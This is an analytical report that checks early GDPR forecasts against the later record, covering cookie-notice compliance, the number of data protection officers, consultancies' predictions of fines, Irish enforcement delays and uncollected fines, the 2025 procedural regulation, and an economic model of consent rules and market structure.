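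In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) examined the choices that cookie notices recorded. They crawled 28,257 European websites and found 1,426 that used the advertising industry's common framework for storing consent. On 141 of these, the notice recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They tested 560 sites more thoroughly and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them.

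An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditors measure. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) crawled 85,443 websites popular in the EU and the UK, clicked through the cookie notices automatically and checked which cookies the sites then set. They detected at least one potential violation on 72.2% of the sites. They also repeated the earlier audits on similar sets of sites. Matte and colleagues had found that about 5% of sites recorded consent after a refusal. On sites using the same industry framework, Bouhoula and colleagues found that 81.9% used advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal. The difference in what they measured probably explains at least part of this gap, because a notice can record a refusal correctly while other code on the page keeps tracking, and only Bouhoula and colleagues' method would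 detect that.

Compliance has since improved from a very low start. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a notice throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The trend is more reliable than the levels, because their method detected only 53.2% of the notices found in a manual check.

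The 2018 figure comes three months before Gartner's date, and by that measure Gartner's "more than 50 percent" greatly understated noncompliance. But the figure is based partly on later standards. The earliest national guidance on cookie notices that Dimova and colleagues date is from 2019, and regulators still disagree about whether the two buttons must appear side by side. A firm that reported full compliance in 2018 may have done so honestly, even if it did not comply under the reading that most regulators later adopted.

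National guidance also seems to matter for compliance. The share of notices with a reject option in September 2024 ranged from 61% in Denmark to 14% in Bulgaria and Lithuania, and it was higher on average where the regulator had published guidelines (a correlation of 0.62). One of the researchers works for the French regulator, which has an interest in that finding. Countries that take privacy seriously may also be more likely both to publish guidelines and to have notices with a reject option.

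In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad sampled 3,000 websites from a worldwide popularity ranking and reached 2,061 of them from the UK (*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, 2026). About half showed a cookie notice. Of those notices, 33% gave no direct way to refuse and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting. They also count a missing notice as a violation, but a site that sets only essential cookies doesn't need one.

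None of this evidence measures the share of all affected companies that complied, which is what Gartner forecast. The audits cover popular websites, and a parts manufacturer whose website had no trackers would pass them even if it mishandled its employees' files. But for firms that track their website visitors, the evidence for Gartner's forecast is about as strong as anyone could expect.

### How many data protection officers

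The IAPP made a forecast that is much easier to check. On 20 April 2016, a week after Parliament's vote, it estimated that the GDPR would require at least 28,000 data protection officers. IAPP's *Study: At least 28,000 DPOs needed to meet GDPR requirements* gives the whole calculation:

| Group | Assumption | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large non-financial companies in the EU | All those with 5,000 or more staff, all in information and communication, and up to half in transport, hospitality and professional services | 11,790 |
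| Banks, other financial institutions and life insurers | All of them | 7,761 |
| American companies | The members of the Safe Harbor data transfer scheme | 4,500 |
| Public bodies | 19 million employees in agencies of 1,000 each, with five agencies sharing an officer | about 4,000 |

Although the IAPP described this as the need "in Europe alone", the European part comes to only about 23,500.

That November, Pfeifle and Heimes (2016) raised the forecast to 75,000 officers worldwide in *Study: GDPR's global reach to require at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide*. They first doubled the American figure to 9,000, because only half of the companies that expected to comply had joined Safe Harbor. They then assumed that other countries would need officers in proportion to their trade with the EU. The US accounted for 17.1% of that trade, so all the EU's trading partners together would need 9,000 ÷ 0.171,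 or about 52,600. Adding the 23,500 for Europe gives roughly 76,000, close to the published total.

Trade is a poor guide to how much personal data a country handles. The method assigned 3,068 data protection officers to Russia and 1,125 to India, although Russia's oil and gas sales to Europe create few records about individuals and Indian call centres serving Europe create many.

Three years later, in the IAPP's *Study: An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe*, Fennessy (2019) collected figures from regulators in 12 countries, which had received at least 376,306 registrations of data protection officers (DPOs). She estimated the rest from the number of businesses in each remaining country, for a total of 500,000 organisations across the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. That total is 21 times the IAPP's earlier forecast for Europe, and the reported registrations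 alone are 16 times the forecast.

Part of the gap arises because the forecast was for officers, while the 500,000 figure is for organisations, and one officer can serve several. In France, almost 52,000 organisations shared just under 18,000 officers. At that ratio, 500,000 organisations would have about 173,000 officers, still seven times the forecast. Germany, which required officers before the GDPR, accounts for close to 200,000 of the organisations. Excluding it reduces the estimate to about 104,000 officers, which is still more than four times the forecast, even though the forecast included Germany.

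The largest error was probably leaving out every company with fewer than 250 employees, the EU's threshold for large firms. The IAPP did this "to be conservative" and acknowledged that many smaller firms would need a data protection officer. Go DPO, a British training company, also counted only large companies when it forecast that about 7,000 in the UK would need an officer, as Research Live's *7000 data protection officers needed for EU rules* reported.

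The estimate for public bodies was also far too low. The IAPP assumed that agencies averaged 1,000 employees, a figure it took from large private companies, but even a small town council needs an officer. Public bodies made 18% of the registrations in Ireland and 35% in Italy. If those shares are typical, between 90,000 and 175,000 public bodies had registered an officer, compared with the 19,000 forecast. Some organisations also went beyond the law. In the IAPP's 2018 survey, nearly half of those with an officer said they had appointed one because the role was valuable, not only because the law required it.

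The IAPP's forecast of "at least 28,000" officers was literally correct, but a minimum that low would have badly misled a university deciding how many to train. The underestimate is also surprising because the IAPP certifies privacy professionals and recommended its own certificates in the same article, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. It seems to have forecast too low out of caution, by leaving out whole groups that it couldn't count confidently.

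Appointing a data protection officer was one of the easiest things the law required, which helps explain why the number of officers boomed while compliance remained incomplete. In Ponemon's survey, 8% of respondents rated it as very difficult, compared with 83% for preparing to report data breaches. A firm that was years away from meeting its other duties could hire a contractor who already served two other companies and register that person with the regulator.

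## Forecasts of billions in fines

Gartner expected most companies to break the new law. Other consultancies forecast what breaking it would cost them, and two of them published totals in the billions in May and June 2017. These forecasters expected large British companies and European banks to pay for their data breaches. Regulators had levied about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, which may make the forecasts look roughly right, but most of that money comes from a few decisions against technology companies, and some of those decisions had nothing to do with breaches.

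### How the consultancies reached their totals

The larger forecast appeared in *FTSE 100 Companies Could Face Up to £5 Billion a Year* (2017), a press release from the management consultancy Oliver Wyman. The FTSE 100 is an index of the hundred largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Oliver Wyman selected those that dealt with many customers and had suffered a known data breach in the previous five years. It took 4% of each company's worldwide turnover in 2015 and added these up to get £25 billion, or £5 billion a year. That implies a combined turnover of £625 billion. Oliver Wyman didn't say which companies it had selected, or how many.

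Taken literally, the £25 billion is what these companies "could owe" for past years if the GDPR had already been in force. Oliver Wyman turned it into a forecast by dividing it by five and assuming that future years would be similar.

The forecast for banks in Consult Hyperion's *GDPR* (2017) is more detailed. The consultancy, which specialises in secure electronic payments, sorted the EU's banks by size and multiplied the number of breaches it expected in each group by an average fine:

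| Banks | Number | Breaches a year | Average fine (€ million) | Fines a year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 32 | 2–3 | 260 | 666 |
| Medium | 75 | 6 | 48 | 288 |
| Small | about 5,000 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Total | | about 129 | | 1,554 |

For the top row, Consult Hyperion found 27 recorded breaches at the 32 largest banks over ten years, so each bank had about an 8% chance of a breach in any year. It set the average fine at 2% of the median bank's revenue, which is the lower of the law's two maximums. This gives

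32 × 0.08 × €260 million ≈ €666 million

The middle row uses the same 8%. For small banks, Consult Hyperion took a worldwide count of breaches in finance, assigned a quarter of them to the EU because about a quarter of the world's banks are there, and subtracted those it had already counted. It then assumed that each remaining breach would cost €5 million. Its only stated reason for that amount was that the banks were small, yet the assumption produces 39% of the total.

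Over three such years, the fines would total €4.66 billion. (One passage gives the same numbers of breaches as a total for all three years, which would cut the forecast by two thirds. This is probably a mistake, since the 8% is a yearly rate.) According to the study, banks "can expect" fines of this size, and the estimate is conservative. Consult Hyperion (2017) wrote more cautiously in its press release that banks "could face" such fines.

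AllClear ID, a company that helps businesses notify and support customers after a breach, commissioned the study. The study advised banks to arrange such help in advance. The Register's *Banks could be stung for €5bn under GDPR* (2017) introduced the study as the latest in a string of "sales pitches".

Before the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British supervisory authority, could fine an organisation no more than £500,000. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, estimated the likely maximum under the new law for every fine the ICO had issued in 2015 and 2016. The 2016 total would have risen from £880,500 to £69 million, 79 times the actual total, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO's 2016 fines would rocket to £69m under GDPR*.

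Nearly £60 million of that came from a single company, the telecoms firm TalkTalk, whose real fine was £400,000. The other fines for 2016 would have grown only about 20-fold, and the 2015 total would have grown 35-fold, from £1 million to £35 million. So the multiple depended heavily on whether the ICO had happened to fine a large company that year.

### A certain fine near the legal maximum

Anyone forecasting fines for data breaches needs an estimate of each term in this product:

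total fines = number of breaches × chance that a breach leads to a fine × average fine

Consult Hyperion had some evidence for the number of breaches, but both it and Oliver Wyman assumed that a fine was certain. They also assumed the fine would be a legal maximum, except in Consult Hyperion's estimate for small banks. Regulators must fit each fine to the case, so the maximum is a poor guide to the average fine. Consult Hyperion acknowledged that regulators would have "considerable discretion" and that well-prepared banks might pay less, but it didn't lower its figures to allow for this.

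Later evidence shows that the 100% was unrealistic. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) uses figures from regulators in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK. Its national totals add up to about 905,000 reports of data breaches between May 2018 and January 2026. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) counts 2,685 fines of all kinds by March 2026. Even if all those fines had punished reported breaches, fewer than one report in 300 would have led to a fine. DLA Piper had to extrapolate some of the counts, and a fine is surely more likely when a big company loses millions of records, but neither point brings the figure anywhere near 100%.

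The assumption about size was also far off, even in a case that did end in a fine. DAC Beachcroft's *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf* reports that after a breach at British Airways, the ICO proposed to fine the airline £183.4 million, or 1.5% of its turnover, and eventually settled on £20 million. The proposed figure implies a turnover of about £12.2 billion, so Oliver Wyman's method would have predicted a fine of £489 million. The actual fine was about a twenty-fourth of that prediction, or 0.16% of turnover. By 2021, regulators and courts in several countries, including Germany, had also significantly cut other large fines before they became final, according to CMS's *New Europe-wide analysis shows GDPR fines are here to stay*.

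### The regulator's own forecast

Elizabeth Denham, who ran the ICO, publicly disagreed with such forecasts in August 2017. She called it "scaremongering" to suggest that maximum fines would become the norm or that the ICO would make early examples of organisations for minor infringements. She also dismissed as "nonsense" predictions that, like NCC Group's, simply scaled up the ICO's old penalties, in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UK watchdog seeks to quell fears about heavy fines under the GDPR*. She said fines would remain a last resort, after warnings, reprimands and orders to change.

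Her evidence was the ICO's record, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarised. In 2016–17 the office closed 17,300 cases and issued fines in 16 of them, about one in 1,100. It had never imposed the maximum fine of £500,000.

This was better evidence of how likely a fine was than either consultancy had, although a "case" at the ICO could be much less serious than a bank losing its customers' data. Denham would also decide the British fines herself, which gave her an advantage over other forecasters but made her forecast partly a statement of policy. The forecast gave no number and covered only Britain, where companies had good reason to read it as reassurance.

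She was right about Britain. More than a year after the law took effect, the ICO's GDPR fines came to €320,000, with some large penalties still pending, according to ITPro's *Data protection fines hit £100m during first 18 months of GDPR*. The ICO issued two GDPR fines in 2024. By January 2026 its total since 2018 was £65 million, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. DLA Piper's table gives a higher figure for Britain of €90.3 million, or about £79 million.

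### How far off the forecasts were

Consult Hyperion's forecast is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. In the GDPR's first three years, regulators fined organisations of every kind €292 million in 661 cases, according to Privacy Affairs' *GDPR Fines Totalling €292 Million Issued in 661 Cases*. Consult Hyperion had forecast that banks alone would be fined 16 times as much.

Banks paid a small part of that. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Finance, Insurance and Consulting* (2025) lists 257 fines totalling €66.9 million over nearly seven years. That total includes insurers and consultancies, so it is an upper limit for banks, apart from eight fines of unknown size.

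Yearly averages allow a comparison with the other forecasts:

| Forecast and comparison | Forecast fines a year | Actual fines a year | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wyman, against all British fines | £5 billion | £8.5–10.4 million | 480–590 |
| Oliver Wyman, against all fines in Europe | £5 billion | £810 million | 6 |
| Consult Hyperion, against fines in finance, insurance and consulting | €1.55 billion | €10 million | about 160 |
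| NCC Group, against all British fines | £69 million | £8.5–10.4 million | 7–8 |

Neither ratio for Oliver Wyman is quite fair. The first counts only British fines, which may exaggerate the error, because FTSE 100 companies do business across Europe and regulators outside the UK can fine them too. But many of the British fines fell on companies outside the FTSE 100, and including those makes the error look smaller. The second ratio unrealistically assumes that FTSE 100 companies paid every GDPR fine in Europe, and even then the forecast would have been six times too high.

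Oliver Wyman could reply that it never predicted £5 billion, because it wrote "up to" £5 billion and only "if they don't comply". A smaller total can't prove that wording wrong, and the same is true of the forecast that compliance costs for American firms "could reach" $150 billion. The ratio therefore measures how wrong a finance director would have been to treat £5 billion as a best guess, as many readers do with a number in a headline.

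As for the condition about compliance, regulators had plenty to fine companies for and mostly chose not to. Regulators in DLA Piper's survey received an average of 443 breach reports a day in the latest year, and the audits of cookie notices found widespread violations. Even if the forecasts prompted some companies to tighten their security, there were still many violations to punish.

Consult Hyperion expected banks to receive about 129 fines a year, averaging €12 million. The wider sector has actually received about 38 a year, averaging €260,000, so the forecast was more than three times too high on the number of fines and about 46 times too high on their size. The Irish regulator fined Bank of Ireland €463,000 in 2022 and €750,000 in 2023, whereas Consult Hyperion's table had even the smallest banks paying €5 million.

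The forecast was also partly wrong about why companies would be fined. Consult Hyperion called the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach the "highest risk item in the GDPR". Poor security is now the most common reason for fines in the sector, but several of the highest fines went to banks that had relied on invalid consent to use customers' data, according to CMS's *Finance, insurance and consulting*.

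NCC Group's estimate came closest, which is surprising because it was built on likely maximum fines. It started from fines the ICO had already issued, so NCC Group did not have to guess how often a breach would lead to a fine. British fines rose to an average of 10 to 12 times the 2016 total. Denham was right that they would not rise by the multiple NCC Group had calculated, but a company that expected no increase would have been wrong.

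### Ten decisions out of thousands

DLA Piper's total of €7.1 billion in fines has grown by about €1.2 billion in each of the last two years. It somewhat overstates GDPR fines because the French figures include fines under cookie rules, but it also leaves out fines that some regulators keep confidential.

The ten largest fines add up to €4.57 billion, or 64% of the total:

| Regulator | Fines among the ten largest (€ million) |
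|---|---|
| Ireland | 1,200; 530; 405; 345; 310; 265; 251; 225 |
| Luxembourg | 746 |
| Netherlands | 290 |

These ten fines are about 0.4% of the 2,685 that CMS counted, and nine of them were against big technology companies. The average fine across Europe is about €2.6 million, but it falls below €1 million without these ten, so the average is a poor guide to the size of a typical fine.

Because the total is so concentrated, one decision can change how accurate a forecast appears. The €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in May 2023 makes up 17% of the total. The total had also jumped two years earlier. It reached €1.58 billion by March 2022, largely because of the €746 million fine in Luxembourg and a €225 million one in Ireland, according to CMS's *GDPR fines exceed EUR 1.5 billion in Europe*.

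The Irish regulator imposed the largest fine on Meta, for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection against surveillance there. The €530 million fine against TikTok in April 2025 was for transfers to China. Together these two fines make up almost a quarter of the total regulators have levied. Neither was for a data breach, so a forecaster who began by counting breaches could not have predicted either.

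### Why Ireland has collected so little

Many large technology companies have their main EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, handles their cases. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 but collected barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%.

The main reason is that under Irish law, a fine from the Commission does not become payable until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the Commission must still ask the Circuit Court for confirmation, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the Commission can't collect anything until the appeal is over. A company fined several hundred million euros can therefore postpone payment, possibly by years, by filing an appeal, even one that is unlikely to succeed.

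The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, last updated in April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines, of which €20 million had been collected. Companies and one government department were appealing or expected to appeal against about €4.02 billion. One fine on Meta accounted for €17 million of the money collected, and most of the rest came from Bank of Ireland, Centric Health and Twitter.

Many of the appeals depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The Data Protection Commission told the newspaper that it did not consider any of the fines uncollectable. It may well be right, since fines can survive long appeals. In March 2025 Luxembourg's Administrative Court rejected Amazon's appeal against the €746 million fine, almost four years after the country's regulator had imposed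 it.

The queue of contested fines is still growing. On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million for its handling of location data, ending an inquiry that began in February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). By November, Google was challenging the fine in court (*Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, The Irish Times, 2026).

None of this makes the 2017 forecasts right, because they were about the fines that companies would face. But it does weaken the argument that big fines would force companies to obey. A company that can keep €1.2 billion for years while its lawyers argue has less reason to change than the size of the fine suggests, though it still has to plan for the possibility of losing.

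### Where low expectations failed

People who expected small fines everywhere were also wrong. Denham's forecast was sound for the ICO, but a technology company based in Dublin would have been foolish to rely on it. By DLA Piper's figures, Ireland alone has levied about 45 times as much in fines as the UK.

Even British companies could not safely predict new fines from the old ones. In 2025 the ICO issued six GDPR penalties totalling more than £20 million, an average of more than £3.3 million each, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The largest, against the outsourcing company Capita, was £14 million, 28 times the old legal limit. Penalties have stayed high since. Bridewell's *Average Value of ICO Monetary Penalties up 370 Percent Since 2023* (2026) puts the average for all the ICO's penalties at almost £3.2 million in the first months of 2026. A company that accepts Denham's view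 that fines are rare may still need to worry about being fined.

Using the old record would have brought the forecast for banks much closer to the real figure. If Consult Hyperion had multiplied its total by Denham's 16 in 17,300, it would have forecast about €1.4 million a year. The real figure was up to €10 million, so this forecast would have been about seven times too low, rather than 160 times too high. But two large errors would have partly cancelled out, because the forecast would have had too few fines and made them too large. It implies one fine of €12 million roughly every eight years, whereas regulators issued dozens of small ones every year.

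Early totals were also a poor guide to later fines, partly because the biggest cross-border cases took years to finish. Fines totaled €292 million by May 2021, or about €97 million a year over the first three years. They then averaged nearly €1.5 billion a year, 15 times as much, although the two averages come from different trackers. Anyone who judged the law weak from the May 2021 total would have been wrong within months. Ross McKean, a partner at DLA Piper, made a better forecast when fines had only just passed £100 million. He told ITPro that he expected momentum to build, with more fines in the millions of euros.

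Before the law applied, a commentator named Gordon suspected that regulators would "try to make an example of one or two household names", according to *'Boiling the ocean'*, a Risk.net article about banks' preparations. This described the pattern quite well, since ten fines make up 64% of the total, and it was much closer than any estimate that spread large penalties across an industry. But Gordon was thinking of banks, because regulators had recently imposed huge penalties on HSBC, Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas in other kinds of cases. The household names turned out to be Meta, Amazon and TikTok.

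## The forecast that one lead authority would make enforcement simple

Nine of the ten largest GDPR fines came from Ireland and Luxembourg because of a rule that the Commission proposed in 2012 to simplify enforcement. Under its draft, a company operating in several member states would answer to a single supervisory authority, in the country of its main establishment. The Commission expected this "one-stop shop" to make enforcement more consistent, give companies legal certainty and reduce their paperwork.

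In December 2013 the Council's legal service warned ministers that the plan could deny people an effective remedy, since they might have to pursue complaints before a regulator and courts in another country. The final law met part of this objection by letting people complain to the regulator at home and requiring the lead authority to consult the regulators of other countries that a case affects, but both protections add steps to the procedure.

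The system also created a workload problem, because it sends cases to the country where a company has its European headquarters. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft all have theirs in Ireland, which has about 1% of the EU's population. A budget based on population alone would have given the Irish regulator very little money for some of the biggest cases in Europe.

### A complaint about Google's location tracking

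On 27 November 2018, seven consumer organisations complained to their own national regulators about Google's tracking of people's locations. According to *Every Step You Take*, a page by their European federation, BEUC, they argued that Google used deceptive design and repeated prompts to get Android users to leave tracking on. If so, the users had not freely consented.

A regulator that receives such a complaint must first work out which authority should lead. That depends on where in the EU the company makes its decisions about personal data, which isn't always obvious. Google ran its European operations from Ireland, as Verdict noted, but the French regulator found that the Irish office did not yet have the power to make those decisions. It therefore imposed its €50 million fine of January 2019 without going through a lead authority. In the location case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission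 did not become the lead authority until July 2019, according to BEUC's *Commercial surveillance by Google. Long delay in GDPR complaints* (2020).

The lead authority then investigates. The Data Protection Commission had been asking Google about location data since August 2018, after a news report on the subject (Data Protection Commission, 2018), but it opened a formal inquiry only on 4 February 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2020). It acted on its own initiative, and the complaints continued as a separate procedure. This worried BEUC because the inquiry's outcome would influence the decision on the complaints, but BEUC's members had rights as parties only to the complaints.

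After the lead authority reaches its findings, it sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects one, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The Board normally has one month to issue a binding ruling, or two if the case is complex. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that complies with the ruling.

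The Irish regulator announced its €403 million fine against Google on 21 September 2026. Duball reported in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that Google had six months to bring its practices into line. According to the Data Protection Commission, the last possible stage is an appeal by the company to Ireland's Circuit Court or High Court, depending on the size of the fine.

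The decision came seven years and ten months after the complaints. The inquiry took 14 months to begin, and the other six and a half years or so passed after the case had reached the right regulator. The decision covers Google's conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) quotes Google's reply that the case was about "historical policies that have since been updated". If Google is right, the order to change its practices came years too late to have much effect. BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told The Guardian that "late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement at all".

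The French fine had taken less than eight months from the first complaints. That case concerned different failings, and one regulator can move faster than several, but one would expect a system meant to simplify enforcement to take less time, not more.

### Where the time goes

In a case against Meta, most of the delay arose before the other regulators had a draft decision to object to. In September 2018 the company reported a breach affecting about 29 million Facebook accounts, around 3 million of them in Europe. The Irish regulator sent its draft decisions to the others in July 2024, and none of them objected, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta €251 Million*. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced the final decisions that December. The drafts therefore came about 70 months after the breach report, and the fine about five months after that.

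Regulators can settle objections quickly. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a case about one person's request for data from Microsoft. Another regulator objected to the Irish regulator's draft, the Irish regulator revised it, and everyone accepted the new version. But disputes with the Board can last for years. The Irish regulator went to court over one part of a set of rulings the Board made in December 2022, and lost in January 2025.

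The Irish regulator has been just as slow in cases that no other country's regulator had any say in, so the one-stop shop does not explain all of the delay. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Its investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but it did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. The final decision, with a fine of €300,000, followed in June 2026, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). The inquiry took about as long as the one into Google.

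The hospital case suggests that much of the delay came from the regulator's own procedures or a lack of staff. The one-stop shop may still have contributed, since the large international cases could have pushed the hospital's case down the queue. Some domestic cases are also faster. The same regulator took only 27 months to complete an inquiry, opened in 2024, into patients' records that a health service had left in disused hospitals. But its inquiry into the company behind Tinder took nearly seven years, from January 2020 to November 2026, and ended in an €11 million fine.

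Companies can also slow investigations. For most of one inquiry, TikTok told the Irish regulator that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, as the inquiry was ending, it admitted that it had stored some there. The regulator finished that inquiry, which covered only remote access from China, and opened a second in July to cover the servers. In another case, someone asked Meta in 2018 for data about them that its ordinary download tools did not provide. The regulator issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and two months later Meta challenged it in court.

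### The Irish caseload

At the end of 2025, the Irish regulator had 295 staff and 87 open inquiries, 53 of them cross-border. It made seven final decisions under the cross-border procedure that year. At that rate it would need more than seven years to finish the 53 cross-border inquiries, even if it opened no new ones. The pace may improve, since it also issued 88 provisional decisions under the same procedure. But six of the seven final decisions each dealt with one person's complaint, and a large inquiry takes far more work.

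The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. Cases include requests for advice, and only 3,385 of the new ones became formal complaints. The Commission concluded 2,569 complaints, so the backlog of complaints grew too. It says many people now use AI tools to write their complaints, which adds to the volume and complexity of the documents it has to read.

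Cross-border complaints are a small part of this caseload:

| Cross-border complaints in Ireland | Number |
|---|---|
| Received since May 2018 with Ireland as lead authority | 1,927 |
| Of those, concluded by the end of 2025 | 1,519 |
| Received in 2025 with Ireland as lead authority | 315 |
| Concluded in 2025 | 208 |
| Of those, settled amicably | 163 |
| Of those, ended by a formal decision | 6 |

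Two thirds of the complaints for which Ireland has been the lead authority came from people who had first gone to a regulator in another country. The negotiators' changes worked in that respect, because these people did not have to approach a foreign authority themselves.

None of the 208 complaints concluded in 2025 led to a fine. In two of the six formal decisions, the regulator found that the company had done nothing wrong. In the other four it issued a reprimand, once with an order to change the company's policies. All four of its fines that year came from broader inquiries, and three of the fines were against Irish public bodies.

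A regulator could fairly answer that fines are the wrong measure. The most common complaint in Ireland is that an organisation hasn't properly answered someone's request to see their data, and that person usually wants the data more than they want the company fined. The Data Protection Commission says a settlement can often be the best outcome for the individual. This is convincing when the problem is a lost email or poor customer service, but less so when a company treats millions of people the same way. Settling with the one person who complained doesn't help the others unless the regulator also opens an inquiry, and those inquiries take six or seven years.

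The Commission's forecast was therefore more accurate for companies than for the people whose data they hold. A technology company with its headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with one regulator under the GDPR, although others can fine it under separate laws, such as the rules on cookies. The prediction that enforcement would be consistent was much less accurate. The GDPR set the same data rules for the whole EU but left most enforcement procedure to national law. Two regulators could agree about what Google had done wrong and still differ over what counted as a valid complaint, who had a right to be heard and when.

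### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has now conceded part of this. On 26 November 2025 it adopted a second regulation, which governs only how regulators handle cross-border cases. The European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) sets out what a complaint must contain, so that the lead authority can't reject one that another regulator has accepted. It also sets deadlines for the early stages, where the GDPR had almost none. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, a law firm's summary, gives the limits for draft decisions:

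| Stage | GDPR | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator passes the complaint to the likely lead authority | No deadline | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case belongs to it | No deadline | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | No such step | 3 months after confirming |
| Lead authority sends the others a draft decision | "Without delay" | 15 months after confirming, or 12 in simple cases |

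In exceptionally complex cases, the lead authority can take another 12 months over the draft.

The GDPR's precise deadlines had applied mainly to the last few weeks of a case, after the draft decision, but most of the delay in the Meta case came before the draft. The new limits rightly target that earlier stage. If they had applied to the complaints about Google, Ireland would have had to confirm its role by about 19 February 2019 and send out a draft by May 2020, or May 2021 with the extension. Even the later date is more than five years before the actual decision.

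The summary of key issues addresses another weakness. Under the GDPR alone, other regulators might not learn that the lead authority had investigated too little until they saw its draft decision, when correcting this could mean starting again. The new regulation lets them comment on the summary while the lead authority is still deciding what to investigate. They have four weeks to comment, and the lead authority has another four to reply.

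Simple disputes should need less of this. If a company has already fixed the problem, for instance by handing over the data a person asked for, a regulator can close the complaint unless that person objects within four weeks. The Irish regulator already settles most of its cross-border complaints, so this rule may save more time in other countries.

Whether the regulators will meet the deadlines is much less certain. A late decision is still valid, and the regulation gives the Irish authority no extra staff. Delay has one real consequence. If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses the new one, another regulator that had warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country under the GDPR's urgency procedure, without having to prove urgency. A company might then face several regulators, which the one-stop shop was supposed to prevent.

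The regulation keeps the lead authorities in place, whereas the AI Act has the Commission's AI Office enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Even the regulation's more modest change met resistance. The European Parliament's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2025) records that Sweden's parliament argued it went against the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can do well enough themselves.

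The new rules apply from 2 April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR began to apply, and only to complaints and investigations that begin after that date. The new deadlines will therefore not cover the three other inquiries into Google that the Irish regulator still had open in September 2026.

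## Forecasts that large platforms would gain and targeted advertising would shrink

Some economists expected the GDPR's consent rules to strengthen large companies like Google and Meta, because small websites would find it harder to get people's permission to use their data. Other forecasters expected the law to weaken large companies by letting people move their data to a competitor. Some marketers feared that it would end targeted advertising, on which both Google and Meta depend.

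More than one of these forecasts could come true, because a company can gain a larger share of a shrinking market. This is roughly what happened to Google and Facebook (now Meta) for a while in 2018.

### How a consent rule can protect a large company

The most carefully argued forecast came from a mathematical model in Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2015). They had finished a draft by September 2011, four months before the Commission proposed the GDPR, so they forecast the effects of consent rules in general, using older EU directives as examples.

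The model has two companies. A "generalist", such as a large news site, covers everything that interests a typical consumer. A "specialist", such as a celebrity gossip site, covers only part of that, but does it better. Both make their money from advertising, and earn more if they can use the consumer's data to target it. The specialist first decides whether to pay the cost of entering the market. Each company then decides whether to use data, and finally the consumer decides which sites to visit. A consent rule adds a fixed burden on the consumer, in time or annoyance, for each company that asks to use their data.

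As an invented example, suppose gossip makes up 20% of the consumer's interests, the generalist's quality is 10 and the specialist's is 13. Adding the specialist is then worth 0.2 × (13 − 10) = 0.6 to the consumer. If the burden of giving consent is 1 on the same scale, the consumer will refuse the specialist's request. They will accept the generalist's, because only the generalist serves the other 80% of their interests, and that service is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

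So the specialist has to show untargeted advertisements. If the consumer's whole attention is worth €100 with targeting and €50 without, the specialist's 20% share brings in €10 instead of €20. If entering the market costs €15, the specialist would enter without the rule but stays out with it. The generalist then earns €100 instead of the €80 it would have earned alongside a competitor.

More generally, let s be the niche's share of the consumer's interests, q the quality of each site, c the cost of consent, F the cost of entry, and p the value of the consumer's whole attention. The rule keeps out a specialist that would otherwise have entered when both of these hold:

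s × (q of specialist − q of generalist) < c

s × p without targeting < F < s × p with targeting

The result depends on consent taking the consumer the same effort however much data the company uses. A single click can cover many uses. If people had to consent again for every extra use, a company with a hundred services would have to ask far more often than a gossip site, and a privacy law might well help small firms.

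Small companies do not always suffer in the model. In the example, a specialist with a quality above 15 could still get consent. If the nuisance of consenting were greater than 8, the generalist couldn't target its advertisements either. Companies that charge their customers can also cut the price to make up for the nuisance, so Campbell and colleagues expected the harm to be worst on free websites, which have no price to cut. They thought standard, easily understood consent forms would reduce the harm.

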